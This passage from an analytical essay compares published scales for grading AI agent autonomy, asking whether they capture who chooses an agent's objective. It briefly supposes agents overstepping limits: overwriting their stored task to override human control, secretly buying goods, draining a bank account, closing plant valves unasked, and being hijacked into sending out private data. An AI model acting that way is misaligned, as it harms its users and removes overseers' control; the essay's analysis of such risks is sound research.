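- H3: the agent and the human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

The scale runs in the opposite direction from that of Morris and colleagues, so H5 means the most human involvement. Shao and colleagues consider tasks at H1 and H2 suitable for automation, and tasks at H3 and above suitable for augmentation, in which AI adds to what a person can do. Like SAE International, they warn that a higher level isn't inherently better.

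The grade applies to the task, so the same agent could handle an H1 task and assist with an H4 task. An H1 grade doesn't show that an agent works alone on the task in practice, since an employer could still insist on checking every step. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later used the same levels to grade conversations with the chatbot Claude instead of tasks.

### The survey of workers and AI experts

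Shao and colleagues built the scale for a survey of American workers. They started with the 18,796 task descriptions in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. They used GPT-4o to select occupations that mainly involve computers and to select tasks that a person can finish on a computer. They also dropped tasks that people do less than once a month, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

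Between January and May 2025, they recruited workers through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten participants, they had 1,500 workers in 104 occupations and ratings for 844 tasks. Workers first answered open questions aloud about their jobs and about AI, then rated only tasks they had done before. For each task, workers considered how much it involved physical action, uncertainty or high stakes, specialist knowledge, and dealing with people. The grade comes from their answer to the next question, which asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively" if an AI system were to assist.

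Shao and colleagues also recruited 52 AI researchers and practitioners to judge what level was feasible with existing technology, and at least two of them rated each task. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Workers and experts gave the same level to 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than experts did for 47.5%, and the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, reports a gap of two levels for 16.4%. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts rated 16 occupations as mostly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. H5 was the workers' leading choice only for editors, and the experts' only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers. Shao and colleagues expect such judgements to shift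 as AI improves, and the experts' ratings describe the systems of early 2025.

On a separate question about how much they would want an AI to do the whole task for them, workers' average answer was favourable for 46.1% of tasks.

Shao and colleagues call the workers' levels "desired" and say that workers prefer more human agency than experts consider necessary. But the survey question is about what would be needed, so a worker who answered H4 may have wanted to stay in charge or may have thought the AI would get the job wrong. The gap between workers and experts probably reflects some of both, since lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability was the most common concern among workers who expressed negative feelings about using it.

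### Objectives as tasks on a list

Each rating starts from a task that someone else wrote. Credit analysts, for example, rated the task of analysing credit data and financial statements to determine the risk of lending money. They could consider who would read the statements and who would judge the risk, but the bank's goal of determining the risk was already part of the task.

Suppose one agent analyses a loan application because a bank manager asked it to, and another decides by itself to do so. If neither needs help after that, the task is at H1 in both cases. As with the user roles, the manager's request can't count as human input, because otherwise no assigned task could be at H1.

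The survey includes choosing objectives when that is part of someone's job. Editors rated planning a publication's contents and assigning stories to writers, and both were among the 20 tasks that workers least wanted to automate. This is weak evidence that people want to keep such choices, since workers wanted to automate tracing lost baggage even less.

The experts apparently thought that setting goals needed people more than most office work did. Shao and colleagues matched the tasks to broader skills and ranked the skills by how much human involvement the experts thought necessary. Organising and prioritising work, which O\*NET describes as developing specific goals and plans, came first, and developing objectives and strategies came fifth. The exact order means little, because the first average covers only six tasks and the second 17.

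The scale can therefore grade the choice of an objective only as a task separate from the work that follows. If an agent picks a newspaper's stories and then writes them, picking and writing get separate levels, and the level for writing would be the same if an editor had picked the stories.

The distinction came up in the interviews. One mathematician described "coming up the problem to work on" as part of the job, and wondered whether AI could produce something new "rather than solving problems people craft". Workers who rated a task H3 or higher could then choose from seven reasons for needing collaboration. The list included specialist knowledge, quality checks, and wanting control over high-stakes decisions, but it didn't include wanting to choose the problem.

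## Ladders defined by the powers handed to the agent

Another way to grade an agent is by which decisions its programmer has left to the language model. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use such a ladder to argue that nobody should build agents at its top level. They work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and publishes tools for using them, and they adapted the ladder from a December 2024 post on the company's blog. The post, by Roucher, Noyan and Wolf, introduced smolagents, a library for building agents.

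Hugging Face's library documentation, *What are agents?*, defines an agent as a program in which a language model's output controls the workflow. The program's level of agency is how much influence the model has over that workflow. This differs from Feng and colleagues' use of "agency" to mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Mitchell and colleagues mostly prefer "autonomy", because philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown that AI systems have them.

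### The five rungs

Hugging Face's documentation illustrates the need for agents with a website that sells surfing trips. Most customers want either to learn about the trips, using the site's search bar, or to talk to the sales team, using its contact form. A programmer can write both paths in advance, and the documentation recommends doing so wherever that is enough, because it avoids a language model's unpredictable mistakes. But no prepared path fits a customer who has forgotten his passport, may be delayed until Wednesday, and wants to know if he can still surf on Tuesday morning with cancellation insurance.

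The same website can serve to illustrate all five rungs:

- A simple processor summarises the customer's message, and the program prints the summary. The model's words have no effect on what the program does next.
- A router reads the message and decides whether the program opens the search page or the contact form.
- With a tool call, the model picks a function, such as a weather lookup, and fills in the beach and the date.
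- A multi-step agent checks the forecast, then travel times, then which staff are free, and decides after each step whether it needs another.
- A fully autonomous agent finds that none of its functions can compare flights, so it writes a program that does and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues give each rung a line of sample code and an entry for who is in control:

| Rung | Sample code | Who is in control |
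|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Human |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | The system decides when functions run, and humans decide how |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Humans decide which functions run, and the system decides how |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Humans decide which functions exist, and the system picks among them and decides when and how to run them |
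| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | System |

The documentation has no control column, and it gives both the tool call and the multi-step agent two stars out of three. It also has a row for systems in which one agent can start another. Mitchell and colleagues instead treat such systems as a way of combining agents from any level.

### What the control column covers

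The entries in the control column cover which functions exist, which of them run, when, and how. A function is a piece of code that does one job, such as fetching a forecast or sending an email. No entry covers the purpose of the functions. An email function could confirm a booking or advertise to every past customer, and the control column would be the same in both cases.

The control column isn't entirely consistent even about functions. At the tool-call rung, it lists humans as controlling which functions the program runs, but in the sample code the model chooses the tool. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), a blog post with an earlier version of the table, lists the system as controlling timing at the router rung, the developer at the tool-call rung, and the system again at the multi-step rung. The sample code is probably a better guide to an agent's rung than the column.

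The blog post is clearer than Mitchell and colleagues about which human is involved. Its column refers only to the developer, who writes the functions, and not to the user, who normally supplies the objective. Mitchell and colleagues replace "developer" with "human" and say that higher rungs correspond to both less input from the user and less code from the developer. These don't always occur together. A developer might write every function for an agent that then runs for a month without user input, while another agent might write all its own code but ask its user questions every few minutes.

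The entry at the top rung is "System", which most likely means that the system has full control over the code but still serves somebody's request, rather than choosing the purpose itself. The sample code beside the entry takes a user's request as its input, and it is the only one of the five samples in which a user appears. In the blog version, the developer still defines the system's high-level functions at this rung. Mitchell and colleagues also explain autonomy as the ability to break a given goal into subtasks and carry them out, and they describe higher-rung agents as controlling more of "how they operate".

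If so, the label "System" overstates the agent's control, because a person who chose every objective but left all the programming to the agent would appear to have kept no control. Shneiderman makes the same complaint about single scales in different terms.

### Changing one line of the program

The documentation's longer code example for the multi-step agent makes the paired-case test unusually concrete. The program starts with a list called `memory` containing one item, `user_defined_task`. The model picks an action based on the list. The program carries out the action, adds it and its result to the list, and repeats the process until the model's output indicates that the task is solved.

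A programmer could build the other half of the selection pair by changing the first line so that the list begins with a task the model has written for itself. The rest of the loop would stay the same, and the agent would stay on the same rung. At the top of the ladder, the programmer could replace the user's request with one from the model, and the agent would remain fully autonomous because it still creates and runs new code. Under Hugging Face's general definition, the altered agents might count as slightly more agentic, since the model now influences the run from its first line, but the table has no row for that difference.

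The ladder does record who may declare an objective finished, which is one of the five decisions about it. Up to the tool-call rung, the programmer decides where the program ends. From the multi-step rung upwards, the model decides whether to continue, and therefore whether the surfer's question has an adequate answer.

Revision is less clear. The loop in the documentation never removes the user's task from the list, so the model could misread the task or drift away from it but cannot replace it. An agent that can write and run any code might be able to overwrite its own stored task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that complete freedom to create and execute code could allow a system to override human control, and overwriting the task would be one way to do so. The power to revise an objective would then be a side effect of the power to program. But if a developer builds two such agents and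 requires only one to ask before changing its task, the rung descriptions do not distinguish between them, because both create and execute new code.

### Proactivity as a separate functionality

Mitchell and colleagues discuss who specifies the goal, but not as part of the ladder. They list nine functionalities that agents offer to varying extents, such as personalisation, adaptability and the range of places where an agent can act. Another is proactivity, which they define as the amount of goal-directed behaviour a system can take without a user directly specifying the goal. They credit the idea to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 listed taking the initiative as a property of agents.

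Their main example is a system that monitors a refrigerator, works out which food is running low, and buys more "without your knowledge". They also mention smart thermostats, which adjust the temperature according to their surroundings and the household habits they have learned.

They call proactivity "related to" autonomy, but an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. An engineer could build the refrigerator system as a router. A model looks at a photograph of the shelves, and if it judges that the milk is low, the program runs an ordering function the engineer wrote. This system is on the second-lowest rung, yet it orders milk without being asked. A programming agent that writes and runs whatever its user requests, then waits for the next request, is on the top rung but shows hardly any proactivity. A buyer who knows only an agent's rung can't tell whether it will act without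 being asked.

So the two agents that cut a homeowner's electricity bill would be at the same level but differ in proactivity, because one of them cut it without being asked. Mitchell and colleagues noticed the distinction that the paired-case test is meant to detect, but they recorded it separately from the level.

Proactivity differs somewhat from choosing the objective, however. Whoever installed the refrigerator system presumably wanted a full refrigerator, so buying milk is only a subgoal. The thermostat has even less choice, since the household wants to be comfortable and the device only sets the temperature. In both examples, a person set the broad purpose once, and the system decides when to act on it. The refrigerator example also mixes initiative with secrecy. If the system announced each purchase an hour in advance, it would be just as proactive under the definition but much less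 alarming.

The definition might cover objective revision, since an agent that replaces its user's goal is also pursuing one that the user didn't specify, but neither example involves such a replacement. Mitchell and colleagues also don't divide proactivity into grades, so two people assessing the same agent would have no common scale for recording how much of it they saw.

In the blog post, Hugging Face states that many modern agents can "develop relevant goals" as well as analyse new situations and take actions that nobody defined in advance. The matching sentence in the paper mentions the situations and the actions but not the goals. The omission is unexplained, but it brings the paper's description of agents closer to its ladder.

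### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. They collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and identified 14 values at stake, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy. They then judged how higher levels of the ladder affect each value. They expect both greater benefits and greater risks for some values, including efficiency, and greater risks for privacy, safety and security.

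The argument about security is the most specific. On the first four rungs, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can limit what it does, such as by blocking it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. The argument about safety is similar, because guardrails cover only what people had in mind when they set them, and the agent can keep creating processes outside them. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the mistake.

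They conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that agents over which people keep some control offer a better balance. Yet they list benefits at the top rung for six of the 14 values, including possible breakthroughs on environmental problems, so by "no clear benefit" they presumably mean none that outweighs the risks. Their ratings are also judgements, unsupported by counts of incidents at each rung. I expect the security argument to hold despite this, because it depends on what a developer can block, not on how often things have gone wrong.

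It is harder to tell which agents the argument against full autonomy covers. In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but the rung's description mentions only creating and executing new code. The difference matters because Hugging Face's documentation recommends that agents write their actions as code. It gives two reasons: programming languages are designed to express what a computer can do, and models can combine and reuse code more easily than entries in a fixed format. An agent that writes code this way, but only on a sealed-off computer with a short list of permitted libraries, fits the rung's description but perhaps not the definition.

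### Whether the argument covers objectives

Mitchell and colleagues support their claim about ceding control by moving up the ladder, whose rungs differ in control over functions and code. They rate risk by rung and never by proactivity. Taken literally, though, "control" also includes control over the objective, which a user cedes by letting an agent decide what to pursue.

Most of the harms they describe can also happen while a person's objective is still in force. They compare the safety risk to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which people tell a machine to make paperclips and the damage comes from its method, which is to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. They also note that an agent may leak confidential information even when people acting in good faith set its goals. The closest case to objective revision is hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs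 an agent to send out private data. But the new objective still comes from a person, and the attack could presumably succeed on an agent well below the top rung.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent with access to someone's bank account, granted so that it can buy things for them, could drain the account. The refrigerator system needs the same access. If its owner caps its spending at the price of a few groceries, unrequested purchases are a nuisance at worst, but if it can spend the whole balance, they could be ruinous. This suggests, though the paper doesn't argue it, that an agent's freedom to choose what to pursue becomes more dangerous as its other powers grow, which would be a reason to assess the two together.

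The paper responds to people who expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous. It argues that if anyone builds such a system, humans should always keep some control over it. The ladder doesn't make clear whether choosing the objective would be enough control.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's levels

A ladder from the security industry does mention goals. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels to help companies decide what controls an agent needs, with numbering borrowed from SAE International's driving levels. Reavis is the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes security guidance. He offers the levels to invite discussion and isn't sure they are worth developing further, so they are not yet a standard.

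- Level 0, no autonomy: the AI provides information or recommendations, and humans perform every action.
- Level 1, assisted: the AI can act, but a human must approve each action first.
- Level 2, supervised: a human approves a plan or a batch of actions, and the AI carries it out without asking again.
- Level 3, conditional: the AI decides and acts within boundaries that humans have defined, such as approving expenses up to $1,000, and refers anything beyond them to a human.
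- Level 4, high autonomy: the AI operates across a broad scope while humans watch for anomalies and step in when something looks wrong.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the AI directs itself, "including the ability to set goals and potentially modify its own behavior", with only strategic oversight from humans.

The first five levels differ in what humans approve, from single actions to plans to boundaries, until at Level 4 they approve nothing in advance and only monitor. The ladder therefore closely resembles the user roles, and it can disagree sharply with the smolagents ladder. Reavis's example of Level 1 is a programming assistant that writes and runs code but shows the developer each proposed action first. On the smolagents ladder, its sample code would look like that of a fully autonomous agent, although the developer's approval might count as a constraint. Reavis treats powers such as running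 code or moving money as capability, which he separates from autonomy, and argues that risk depends on both.

The AI sets goals only at Level 5. No level covers changing a goal that somebody has already given the AI, unless this counts as modifying its own behaviour. Reavis doesn't think Level 5 is suitable for companies today, because the mechanisms to control such a system don't exist, and he recommends treating it as a research question.

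The paired-case test therefore gives a different result here than it does for the smolagents ladder, at least near the top. If two agents operate across a broad scope with humans only monitoring them, but one works towards a goal from its owner and the other sets its own, the first fits Level 4 and the second fits Level 5. The two levels can be hard to tell apart. Reavis's example of Level 4 is an AI that continuously looks for security problems and fixes them. It finds its own work, much as the refrigerator system does, but under a standing purpose that people chose.

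The test fails at the lower levels. An agent could notice a homeowner's electricity bill, decide to reduce it, and then ask her to approve every step. The agent has set its own goal, which Reavis mentions only at Level 5. But an assessor would almost certainly place it at Level 1, because the criteria for the lower levels are about approvals and this agent meets the Level 1 criteria exactly.

In a company, that choice would determine who must approve the agent's use. Reavis suggests that the owner of the business area could authorise a Level 1 system without other approval and review it once a year. Level 3 might need a formal review board, and Level 4 might need senior executives to sign off and accept the risk, with reviews as often as weekly. An agent that asks permission for each action would get the lightest oversight of any system that can act, even if it picks its own objectives.

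## Profiles that separate goal complexity from independence

An agent that picks its own objectives but asks permission for every step is hard to place on a single scale. A profile grades an agent separately on several dimensions, so one grade could cover permissions and another the choice of objectives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed a profile with one dimension for autonomy and another for goals. Most levels of the goal dimension concern how hard a goal is to pursue, and only the highest involves choosing one.

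### Two lists from 2023

Two earlier papers had already broken agency down into dimensions. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate harms from machine-learning systems that people don't fully control. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal "provided by operators or designers" without concrete instructions for doing so. The goal's source is part of the definition, but it is the same for every system, so it can't affect the grade.
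- Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. This concerns only the pursuit of a goal.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. This is also about pursuit, because a system could chase an objective equally hard whoever chose it.
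- Long-term planning is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead. It also concerns pursuit, since the planning serves a goal that is already there.

Chan and colleagues illustrate increasing agency with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up their bibliographies and write everything down. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest itself. The user still chooses the topic but no longer chooses the papers, and may not be able to.

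Chan and colleagues keep the goal's source fixed because they base their picture of agency partly on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation. In that theory, the agent acts to achieve the principal's goals, although the two have different incentives and information. Chan and colleagues write that people might specify a task "but not *how* to solve that task".

Chan and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency. Autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, and they think the word "autonomy" conflates things that are better kept separate. Many factory robots are highly autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator. But the robots work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues don't consider them agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts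 the same four characteristics and also describes the goal as "provided to" the system.

The other list comes from a white paper by OpenAI staff. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, use the word "agenticness" for how well a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. They divide it into four components:

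- Goal complexity is how challenging the system's goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. A system that answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the same questions by subject.
- Environmental complexity is how complicated the surroundings are in which the system can succeed. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
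- Adaptability is how well the system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances, as a human customer-service representative can and an automated system with fixed rules can't.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

All four components are about how a system pursues goals. Shavit and colleagues generally think of agentic systems as pursuing goals defined by humans, "rather than fully-autonomous systems that set their own goals", and they distinguish agenticness from self-motivation. A footnote assumes that a system has goals "including externally-defined goals", which implies there could be others, but none of the four components would grade those. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*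 (2025) reuses the components and limits itself to "human-defined goals".

The two agents that cut the same electricity bill, one at the homeowner's request and one on its own initiative, would get the same grades on seven of these eight dimensions. On the eighth, underspecification, a strict assessor might give the self-starting agent a lower grade because no operator or designer provided its goal. That would be odd, since the agent that chose its own objective would then look less agentic.

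### Four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the driving levels of SAE International. In substance, the scales for autonomy and goal complexity are as follows:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system depends entirely on its principal and acts only as the principal dictates | The system has no goal, so it isn't an agent |
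| 1 | It automates one task, and the principal directly oversees the others | It pursues one unified goal fairly directly |
| 2 | It automates a range of tasks, but the principal stays engaged and ready to take over | It pursues one unified goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| 3 | It does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical determinations | It breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
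| 4 | It does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with the principal's oversight outside them | It breaks a complex goal into many subgoals, which it has to balance and sequence and which may be hard in themselves |
| 5 | It can do all tasks without oversight or control | It can do all of the above, and can also generate its own goal structures and interpret underspecified objectives |

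Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and change it. The grade combines the size of the agent's impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with the kind of environment (simulated, mediated by humans, or physical). If each is numbered from 1 to 3, the efficacy level is their sum minus one. An agent with constrained impact in a simulation is at E.1, and one with comprehensive control over physical infrastructure is at E.5. An agent that can only observe is at E.0 in any environment.

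Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle. An agent at G.1 has mastered one task, such as a single game. At G.2 it has mastered a set of closely related tasks, at G.3 several domains that need different mental abilities, at G.4 most human cognitive domains, and at G.5 all of them. Lassiter and Bent object that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define what it takes to "master" a task.

Goal complexity is the dimension that matters most here. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain it by contrasting turning off a light switch with finding a suitable life partner or setting the right interest rate for a national economy. They also compare it to a maze, which gets harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more things to do in parallel. Trade-offs make a goal more complex, as when a drone has to search a wide area while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Constraints do too, as when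 an agent has to achieve one thing without letting another happen.

### The four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems: AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control; and a Waymo self-driving car.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
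|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy but are two levels apart in goal complexity. Claude and Waymo have the same goal complexity, but Waymo is more autonomous. A single scale would have to rank these systems in one order and would lose most of that information, which is why one might want separate dimensions.

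The scores are also judgements, and a couple of them are debatable. ChatGPT-3.5 is scored GC.3, the level at which an agent can break a complex goal into subgoals, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that it lacks the reasoning to do this when requests are complex enough. AlphaGo is scored only GC.2 because it has one unified goal, to maximise its probability of winning. Yet they note that Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms, and they cite AlphaGo's superhuman play as an example of what goal complexity can unlock.

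Shavit and colleagues would probably assess AlphaGo differently because they ask how challenging the goal would be for a human, and beating the world's best Go players is very challenging. AlphaGo would do badly only on the range of goals. Both papers use the term "goal complexity", but their grades for it are not interchangeable.

In Waymo's profile, the main goal is safe transport to a destination chosen by the passenger. Waymo still has the highest autonomy grade of the four systems and shares the highest grade for goal complexity. Therefore, at least up to level 4, neither grade requires an agent to choose its own objective.

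### Complexity and source

Either a person or the agent can choose a goal, whether it is simple or complex. A person might ask an agent to switch off a lamp or to plan a national rail timetable, and an agent could in principle take up either job unasked.

One measure of goal complexity that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest is plan length, the number of steps a task takes, judged against the effort it normally requires of a human. Another is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. Neither measure depends on who chose the goal. If the goal is to cut an electricity bill by a tenth before December, its shortest description has the same length and the plan has the same number of steps whether the homeowner or the agent set it.

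Their suggestion of Shannon entropy looks at first like an exception. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. If an agent may end up with any of several goals, and goal *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log₂ *p<sub>i</sub>*

Entropy measures how hard an agent's goal is to guess in advance, so it doesn't show whether the agent or its owner chose the goal. If a household agent's goal each morning is one of eight, all equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits whether the agent or the owner chooses. If the goal is the same every morning, the entropy is 0, again regardless of who chooses it.

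Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to grade goal complexity because complex goals make it harder to verify that an agent is doing what people want. When the goal is simple, a tester can compare the agent's output with its instructions, for example by checking its document summaries against summaries that people wrote. An agent with a complex goal may make long-term plans or trade-offs that people can't easily judge, so testers need more advanced methods, such as examining the model's internal workings.

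A simple goal is usually easy to verify when a person supplies it, because a tester can compare the output with the instructions. If an agent chose the goal, there are no instructions to compare the output with. A tester could see that the agent had summarised a document accurately but not know whether anyone wanted a summary. A simple goal that an agent chose may therefore be harder to verify than its level of complexity suggests.

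### Where the choice of objective appears

None of the six autonomy levels mentions choosing an objective. The closest wording is at A.3, where an agent needs its principal's input for "critical determinations". This doesn't seem to include choosing the objective, though that is arguably as critical as any determination. If it did, an agent that relied on a person for its objective could be placed no higher than A.3, yet Waymo is at A.4 and its passengers choose the destination.

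Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 partly because it needs a human to initiate tasks, and they note in AlphaGo's profile that people have to start and end its games. So an agent that started tasks unprompted might get a slightly higher autonomy grade in practice. But an agent can start a task without choosing it. If a timer started AlphaGo's games, AlphaGo would still play Go because people built it to.

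On goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that more capable agents can "form or pursue more complex goals". Because of the "or", an agent can qualify by pursuing goals without forming them, and levels 1 to 4 require only pursuit. Only GC.5 adds the ability to "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way and interpret underspecified objectives".

"Goal structures" probably includes objectives, although the phrase could mean only the hierarchy of subgoals under an objective that somebody else supplied. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe such a hierarchy as having abstract goals at the top, more specific subgoals in the middle and actions at the bottom. An agent at GC.3 or GC.4 can already produce the lower parts, so generating a whole structure should mean supplying the top as well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also remark that AlphaGo "cannot generate goals outside of Go gameplay",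 which suggests that a more capable agent could invent a new aim.

A footnote to GC.5 comes closest to objective revision. It describes a goal system that becomes "self-modifying and self-generating" and can "fundamentally reformulate goals" when something in its environment disturbs it. An agent might do this if the homeowner's cheap supplier went bankrupt and no other supplier could match the price, making a lower bill unachievable. The footnote doesn't cover an agent that drops an achievable goal because it prefers another, and it doesn't mention whether the principal has to agree to the change.

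Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention the choice of objective under generality, where they write that more general agents can "establish and pursue self-set objectives across domains", rather than just carrying out predefined tasks. But their six levels of generality depend only on how many kinds of task an agent can do, so an agent could reach G.5 by doing every human cognitive task on request. Even if deciding what is worth doing counts as a human cognitive task, as it arguably should since it is part of an editor's or a mathematician's job, it would be one task among thousands and would hardly affect the grade.

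Later papers differ on whether forming goals belongs under autonomy or goal complexity. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it under autonomy. It divides "goal-directed autonomy" into formulating goals, planning for them and sticking to them, and calls generating and refining goals a key aspect of autonomy. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) keeps it under goal complexity but changes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording from "form or pursue" to "form and pursue". Taken literally, the new wording would exclude Waymo, which pursues a complex goal it did not form.

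The disagreement could affect experiments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent, then varies only autonomy between its scenarios and holds efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. It treats self-direction as one of several factors that determine autonomy. If researchers added a scenario in which the AI picks its own goal, someone who regarded this as self-direction would think only autonomy had changed. Someone who followed the wording of GC.5 would think goal complexity had changed, which would make the comparison invalid.

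Some researchers don't separate goal complexity from independence. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the highest task complexity at which it succeeds from start to finish at or above a chosen rate. Anyone with a set of test tasks can calculate this measure. But the testers choose the tasks in advance, and a strong agent told to check every step with its user would keep its high grade, because the definition is based on what the agent could complete.

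### What GC.5 combines

GC.5 puts two different abilities into one level. One of them, interpreting an underspecified objective, begins with somebody's request. Shavit and colleagues expect that information about what users want will almost always be unclear or incomplete, because users don't want to explain their whole background to get help with a simple task. They suggest giving agents default preferences, such as an assumption that users would rather not spend money, and training agents to ask when they are unsure. In their example of a failure, a user who doesn't live in Japan asks for supplies to bake a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The agent chose a terrible way to pursue an objective that the user had set.

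An agent can generate a goal without receiving a request, so it could be good at this and poor at interpreting loose requests, or the reverse. Read strictly, GC.5 requires both abilities. Among agents that meet the requirements of GC.4, one that also generates its own goals but can't interpret loose requests would therefore get the same grade as one that can do neither. A lenient assessor might accept either ability as enough for GC.5, but then an assistant that only handles vague instructions well would get the same grade as an agent that sets its own agenda.

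The published profiles suggest that interpretation alone isn't enough for a higher goal-complexity level. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually interpret loosely worded requests sensibly, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put them at GC.3 and GC.4. They may have had a more demanding kind of interpretation in mind, but they don't describe it.

The scale also has no level for an agent that chooses its own simple goals, because a GC.5 agent must be able to do everything on the lower levels. A household agent might look around each morning, choose one thing to do without being told, such as switching off a lamp, and do it in a single action. Only GC.5 agents are supposed to choose their own goals, but this one can't be at GC.5 because it can't break a complex goal into subgoals. An assessor would have to put it at GC.1, together with an agent that switches off the same lamp when told to.

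This matters little for lamps, but closing a valve in a chemical plant is just as simple a goal, and an agent that decided by itself when to close valves could do serious damage. People could learn about that risk from the agent's efficacy grade, but no grade in its profile would show that it had started closing valves without being asked.

Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) has much the same difficulty with a simpler scale. It defines the goal dimension as the ability to "form, understand, and pursue objectives" and divides it into threshold, intermediate and advanced levels. Forming abstract goals appears only at the advanced level, together with complex planning. The example is a teaching system that decides a student should develop critical thinking, plans how to achieve this and changes its aims as the student progresses.

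Two of Bent's worked examples come close to a paired-case test. Bent places a personal assistant at the intermediate level because it handles a calendar, travel plans and phone calls, "although its goals remain primarily user-defined rather than self-generated". The "although" suggests that user-defined goals count against it. Bent also places the characters in Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on language models, at the intermediate level, and describes them as able to form and pursue multiple objectives. The assistant and the characters differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but forming goals evidently wasn't enough to earn the characters a higher level than an assistant that mostly gets its goals from its user.

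A separate scale for initiative would avoid some of this. Lassiter and Bent reproduce the wording of GC.5 unchanged, but they also report a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores a system's "volition" from 0 to 4. A system at 0 acts only when prompted, and a system at 4 sustains "self-directed agency across contexts". Volition is scored separately from goal complexity, so a system could score high on it without reaching GC.5. The volition score still depends partly on complexity, because a system reaches 3 by launching multi-step plans on its own, which the lamp-switching agent couldn't do.

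### Ability and authority

The levels of goal complexity describe what an agent is able to do, not what it is allowed to do. The ability to form goals comes from the model and the software around it, and a tester could look for it by giving the agent no instructions and seeing whether it comes up with anything worth doing. The authority to form goals comes from the people responsible for the agent, so the tester would have to read the agent's instructions and permissions, or ask those people what they had agreed to.

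An agent's ability to form complex goals can vary separately from its authority to choose its own goals. A company might take a model that is good at inventing research projects and restrict it to jobs that staff assign, which leaves it with the ability but not the authority. A family might give a crude household agent full authority by telling it to do whatever it considers useful, but the agent might have so little ability that it never does more than switch off lamps.

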